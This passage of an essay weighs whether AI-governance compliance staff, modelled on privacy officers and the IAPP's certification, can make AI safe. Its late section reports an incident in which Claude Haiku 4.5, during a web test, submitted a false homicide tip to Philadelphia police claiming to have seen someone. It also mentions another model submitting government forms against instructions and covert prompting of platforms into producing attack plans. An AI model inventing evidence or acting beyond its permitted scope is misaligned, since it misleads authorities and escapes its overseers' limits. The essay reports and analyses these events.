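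AIGP examination fees are probably a small part of that. If 4,000 people had each passed at the first attempt and paid the full non-member price, the IAPP would have collected about $3.2 million since 2024, less than 5% of one year's revenue. This estimate excludes failed attempts, courses, conferences and new memberships, which may well bring in more. AI governance also gives the association a way to keep growing if demand for privacy staff levels off.

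At least 16 of the 45 organisations that backed the IAPP's training in 2023 sell legal advice, consultancy or governance software, so they also gain when companies worry about AI compliance. The software vendor Credo AI is unusually involved. It supported the training, co-produced the IAPP's 2025 survey and now has its founder on the advisory board. The predicted demand may still be real, and some of these firms need trained staff themselves. But an employer deciding how many people to hire should want an estimate from someone who doesn't sell the training.

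The IAPP does not appear to have answered the charge of self-interest directly, but it has answered a related one. In a newsletter from the IAPP (2025), Kris Klein, who leads the association in Canada, recalled that his friend Omer Tene had once suggested on LinkedIn that privacy and AI should mix less than Hughes wanted. Klein thought Tene was partly playing devil's advocate, and replied that the two fields had plainly become intertwined by 2025. That may be true, but the IAPP helped to intertwine them, so the overlap is poor evidence that they belonged together.

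### What the EU's delay does to the argument

The EU has since postponed the deadline that gave the IAPP's argument much of its urgency. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The retailer therefore has 16 more months to meet the high-risk rules for its hiring software, and less reason to recruit anyone now.

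The delay also gives employers a chance to avoid the rush that followed the GDPR. Casovan made this point in her column after the Dublin conference in June 2026, where she found practitioners realising that December 2027 was "still not a lot of time". She has an interest in saying so, but large companies do need time to find every AI system they use and decide which rules apply.

Those companies are waiting for technical standards as well as trained governance staff. Experts are still writing the standards, and much of what compliance will mean in practice depends on them. On Casovan's panel in Dublin, the lawyer Barry Scannell said legal professionals would have to get comfortable in "deeply technical territory". Anita Prinzie, a standards specialist, said the drafting groups needed more technical experts. The certificate exam will not supply many of them, because two thirds of its questions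 are on law and process.

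## Whether a compliance profession can make AI safe

The value of the new profession depends on how much law and process can do to make AI safe. The best evidence comes from privacy. Companies have employed privacy officers for more than two decades, and researchers who went inside companies to study what difference these officers make have reached conflicting conclusions.

### When paperwork replaces protection

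In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Ezra Waldman asked how much of a privacy officer's policies remained by the time engineers wrote the code. Waldman, a law professor with a doctorate in sociology, interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers in 2016 and 2017, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. His article covers the technologists who had worked at high-tech companies.

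Few of them remembered meeting privacy staff to discuss a design. Eleven recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case from a five-minute video. Many didn't know of any checklist or assessment they were supposed to use. Nine equated privacy with encryption, which keeps hackers out but doesn't limit what the company itself does with the data. Having a privacy team had given engineers a reason not to think about privacy. Waldman said in the IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground* that they would say "Other people do privacy".

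*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) explains how paperwork can come to replace privacy protection. It draws on legal endogeneity, a theory Lauren Edelman developed by studying workplace discrimination law. A legislature passes a vague law, and compliance staff decide what it requires. They tend to read it as a list of risks to their employer, and write policies, training and checklists to reduce those risks. Judges and regulators need some way to tell whether a company has complied, so they accept the paperwork as proof, and companies end up largely writing the rules meant to restrain them.

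His best example is Google. A 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to obtain regular independent assessments of its privacy programme. The first assessment concluded that Google's controls were working well enough. In the redacted public version, the evidence for this was Google's own description of its programme, though the deleted passages may contain more. A former Google employee also remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

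The same thing could easily happen with the retailer's hiring software. The vendor could supply a fairness report based on its own answers to an auditor's questions, the retailer could file it, and the retailer's auditor could later confirm that it is on file, without any of them testing the software.

Waldman has firsthand knowledge of the privacy profession he criticizes. He watched privacy staff swap compliance advice at the IAPP's national conference, and *Designing Without Privacy* won an IAPP award for best paper. But he was writing about privacy years before Fennessy's podcast, so he wasn't replying to her. He doesn't claim that his interviewees represent all technologists. About a third were referred by other interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of similar people, and he did the interviews before the GDPR took effect. Companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention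 were better at building privacy into their products, which suggests that enforcement can make compliance more than symbolic.

Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), makes a stronger claim. It draws on nearly four years of fieldwork to argue that even privacy staff who see themselves as advocates end up serving corporate surveillance. Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, told him in an interview that many of these people really care about privacy. Waldman agrees, but thinks their employers' incentives defeat their efforts. That is plausible for companies that depend on personal data, but less obviously true of a retailer, which sells goods and may lose little by dropping a bad hiring tool.

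### Privacy officers who changed their companies

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. US privacy law was patchy, but these officers had gone beyond it by asking what customers would expect a company to do with their data, as well as whether a privacy notice allowed it.

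For their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, the two conducted more than 100 interviews in the US, Germany, France, Spain and the UK, including some with engineers and regulators. They told Solove that in the strongest programmes, the privacy officer had access to the board and spent time with regulators and campaigners outside the company, and trained staff worked inside the business units. One American company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 handling it within their own units.

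Leading German companies had programmes like this, while those in France and Spain described something closer to box-checking. All three countries were under the same EU directive at the time, although each had its own law and regulator. A legal duty and a job title were evidently not enough to produce a strong programme.

Bamberger and Mulligan's main example of change is Yahoo. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. They credit the privacy and human rights staff whom Yahoo had empowered in between, since the law hadn't changed. But Yahoo had also been through lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing, and might have behaved differently even without those staff.

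These findings conflict with Waldman's less than they first appear to. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately picked the leaders, so their findings show what privacy officers can achieve, not what they usually achieve. Waldman spoke to the people who were supposed to carry out such officers' policies. He says the hopeful account has "yet to be fully realized", not that it is false. In *Privacy Law in Practice*, Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner read the existing research similarly, concluding that privacy staff know their subject but their organisations limit what they can do.

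An employer setting up AI governance should therefore make sure the person in charge can delay a launch and has colleagues in the engineering teams. Someone who first hears of a new model when a form arrives is in the position Waldman describes. Years before Fennessy's podcast, Bamberger and Mulligan also told Solove that privacy leads were already dealing with machine learning, fairness and data ethics, which supports her account of how the work reached them.

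### Systems that change after approval

A careful review can still go out of date. Anjella Shirkhanloo, a privacy lawyer at the software company Alteryx, warned on the IAPP's site that vendors may update a model without telling their customers. A model can also get worse without being changed, because the world stops resembling the data it learned from, which engineers call drift. Suppose the retailer approves its hiring software in January and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March. The retailer is then using a model that its January fairness test didn't cover. The privacy team knows to reopen an assessment when a project changes, but nobody has told it about the new model.

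Kristin Butler, a deputy security chief at Personify Health, adds in *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* that staff adopt AI tools without going through procurement, so an annual review may miss them. She wants companies to record each tool when someone starts using it and then monitor how it behaves. She also thinks "human in the loop", the assurance that a person checks the AI's output, has become "a design claim more than a control".

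Bhavanishankar Ravindra, in *AI governance beyond compliance* (August 2026), explains how that check can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Employees keep the formal power to overrule a system, but disagreeing with it starts to feel unreasonable, and eventually they approve whatever it recommends. The retailer could check for this by counting how often its recruiters depart from the software's ranking. If they never do so in 500 applications, the ranking might be excellent, but more likely the recruiters have stopped reviewing it.

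Matthew Grimes of Cambridge Judge Business School makes the broadest version of the argument in the school's *Securing the Future* (2026). He compares AI compliance with the tests that banks passed before the 2008 financial crisis, which were not designed to detect the exposures that made them fail. The comparison is fair, though the article also promotes his course for company directors.

These four were criticising compliance in general, not answering Fennessy, although three of them did so on the IAPP's own site. Most of their remedies are also more and better compliance. For example, the retailer can require the vendor by contract to announce updates, and can then repeat the fairness test after each one. That deals with a changing product as long as the retailer knows what to test for.

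### High-risk systems and catastrophic risk

The AI Act labels a system high-risk mostly because of how it is used, so the label covers the retailer's hiring software even if the underlying model is simple. Catastrophic risk depends much more on what a model can do and whether anyone can control it. A developer might have a very capable unreleased model that it uses only to help build the next one. Because that model doesn't rank applicants or approve loans, it may fall outside the list of high-risk uses. The Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models, but those apply to the developer.

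The retailer can't assess this kind of risk from paperwork, because a vendor's documents can contain only what somebody with the right access and skills has already investigated. Refusing to buy wouldn't help much either, because the developer would continue its research.

Laws aimed at developers have a related weakness. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, wrote in December 2026 that the first such laws treat a model as a finished object that someone can inspect at set points. He cites covert tests in which the US Government Accountability Office used prompts to get four leading AI platforms to produce feasible plans for attacks that would damage national security and the economy. The office would not have learned this from the platforms' safety policies.

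He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. It warned in November that public evidence can't rule out a drastic acceleration of AI research within the next couple of years, in which capabilities improve too quickly for people to understand the risks and respond. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows roughly tenfold between annual reviews.

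The remedies that Zweifel-Keegan describes are still rules that somebody has to comply with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers assess risks during training and internal use, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. A bill in the House of Representatives would make developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their research. A compliance officer can check that a company waited 60 days, but people who study the models have to judge whether that is long enough.

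### What compliance can do

Nuclear power is the best example for those who think a compliance profession can make AI safe. Plants employ teams to collect evidence that staff followed the safety rules at every stage. Suppliers have to provide their own evidence, which the team checks before the plant buys from them. Inspectors can arrive at any time. The paperwork lets people who weren't there tell whether the engineers did the tests.

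Many buyers of AI have nothing like it. More than 150 US cities used the same AI system, whose accuracy rating came from the vendor's marketing department. This came out more or less by accident in a court case. Any city could have found out before paying by asking who measured the accuracy and how.

Privacy assessments have also exposed failures. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. A good privacy officer should make sure such checks are done.

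Nuclear compliance works because it has sound engineering to enforce. Engineers understand how reactors fail and can set a maximum temperature or pressure, and compliance staff then check that the plant stays below it. Much of the equivalent engineering doesn't exist for the most capable AI models. For example, nobody can yet write a comparable limit for how deceptive a model may be, or measure its deceptiveness reliably.

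In a column on 2 December 2026, Casovan argued that people outside the AI developers, who buy, use and govern AI, also have a crucial role in shaping how it develops. She reported a concern from her panel at the IAPP's Brussels congress that fear of catastrophe can overshadow the problems AI is causing now. Casovan has an interest in defending these people because her centre trains them, but the concern is reasonable. Research into whether a future model might escape human control does not help a rejected applicant. Attention to current problems can also overshadow catastrophic risks, because a company busy with paperwork for high-risk systems may conclude that it has dealt with AI safety.

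The US government is now relying on compliance measures for AI developers too. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend heavily on whether the auditors can test models and read internal records. If the auditors have to rely on what managers tell them, the result could closely resemble Google's privacy assessment.

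### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A small incident at Anthropic shows where the two kinds of expertise meet. On 18 July 2026, the company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description and the model had seen nobody.

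To a safety researcher, this is a technical failure. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, though it had not asked for false evidence in a murder case either. Adding forms to the list would cover this case but not the next unforeseen one. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Mae Anderson (2026) reported a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The researcher would want to know why the model treated a murder inquiry as practice material, and whether different training would give it better judgement in situations its instructions don't cover.

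The delay that followed is a more familiar failure to a privacy manager. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and Anthropic published its account only on 9 October, 12 weeks after the event. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, so privacy teams decide in advance who will investigate and who will decide whether to report. Anthropic could have had a similar procedure for false submissions to outside websites without knowing how to make the model more honest.

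A reporting deadline wouldn't have fixed everything, because the 72 hours start only when the company knows what has happened. The police's two months include the time before Anthropic noticed. Finding one false tip among a large number of automated runs takes monitoring software that engineers have to build.

The simplest precaution, turning off live internet access, required no research. Anthropic has since done this for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Before the test, a governance reviewer with no technical training could have asked why the model needed to reach real websites and who would read the logs. The police's controls also helped, because their system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. This supports Casovan's point that organisations other than the developer affect how much harm a model does.

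### Whether the danger lies in the use or the model

Privacy and governance staff can catch many harms that come from how an organisation uses AI, including unfair rankings if they have a statistician's help. They can't find out whether a model deceives its testers or could help someone build a weapon, because that takes researchers with access to the model. Those researchers may know little about employment law or how a recruiter uses a ranking. Neither group can control the speed of development across the industry unless governments or the developers themselves agree to limit it.

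People who disagree about AI safety as compliance often disagree about which of these harms matter most. If the main danger is that thousands of organisations will use AI carelessly, then thousands of trained governance staff are a sensible response, and privacy teams are an obvious place to find them. Good governance at the organisations that buy AI would hardly reduce the danger if it lies mainly in the models themselves, because the trouble would start at a handful of developers before the models were sold. Present harms are easier to count than the risk of catastrophe. METR warns that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than a forecast, but a catastrophe could be far worse than anything a hiring tool does and might leave no chance to learn from it.

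The retailer can act only on its own use of AI, so it doesn't have to settle whether a compliance profession can make AI safe, but the six companies in the White House plan do. Any of them could meet the 31 December deadline by staffing its safety team with experienced compliance officers and still have nobody on the team who can test the models.
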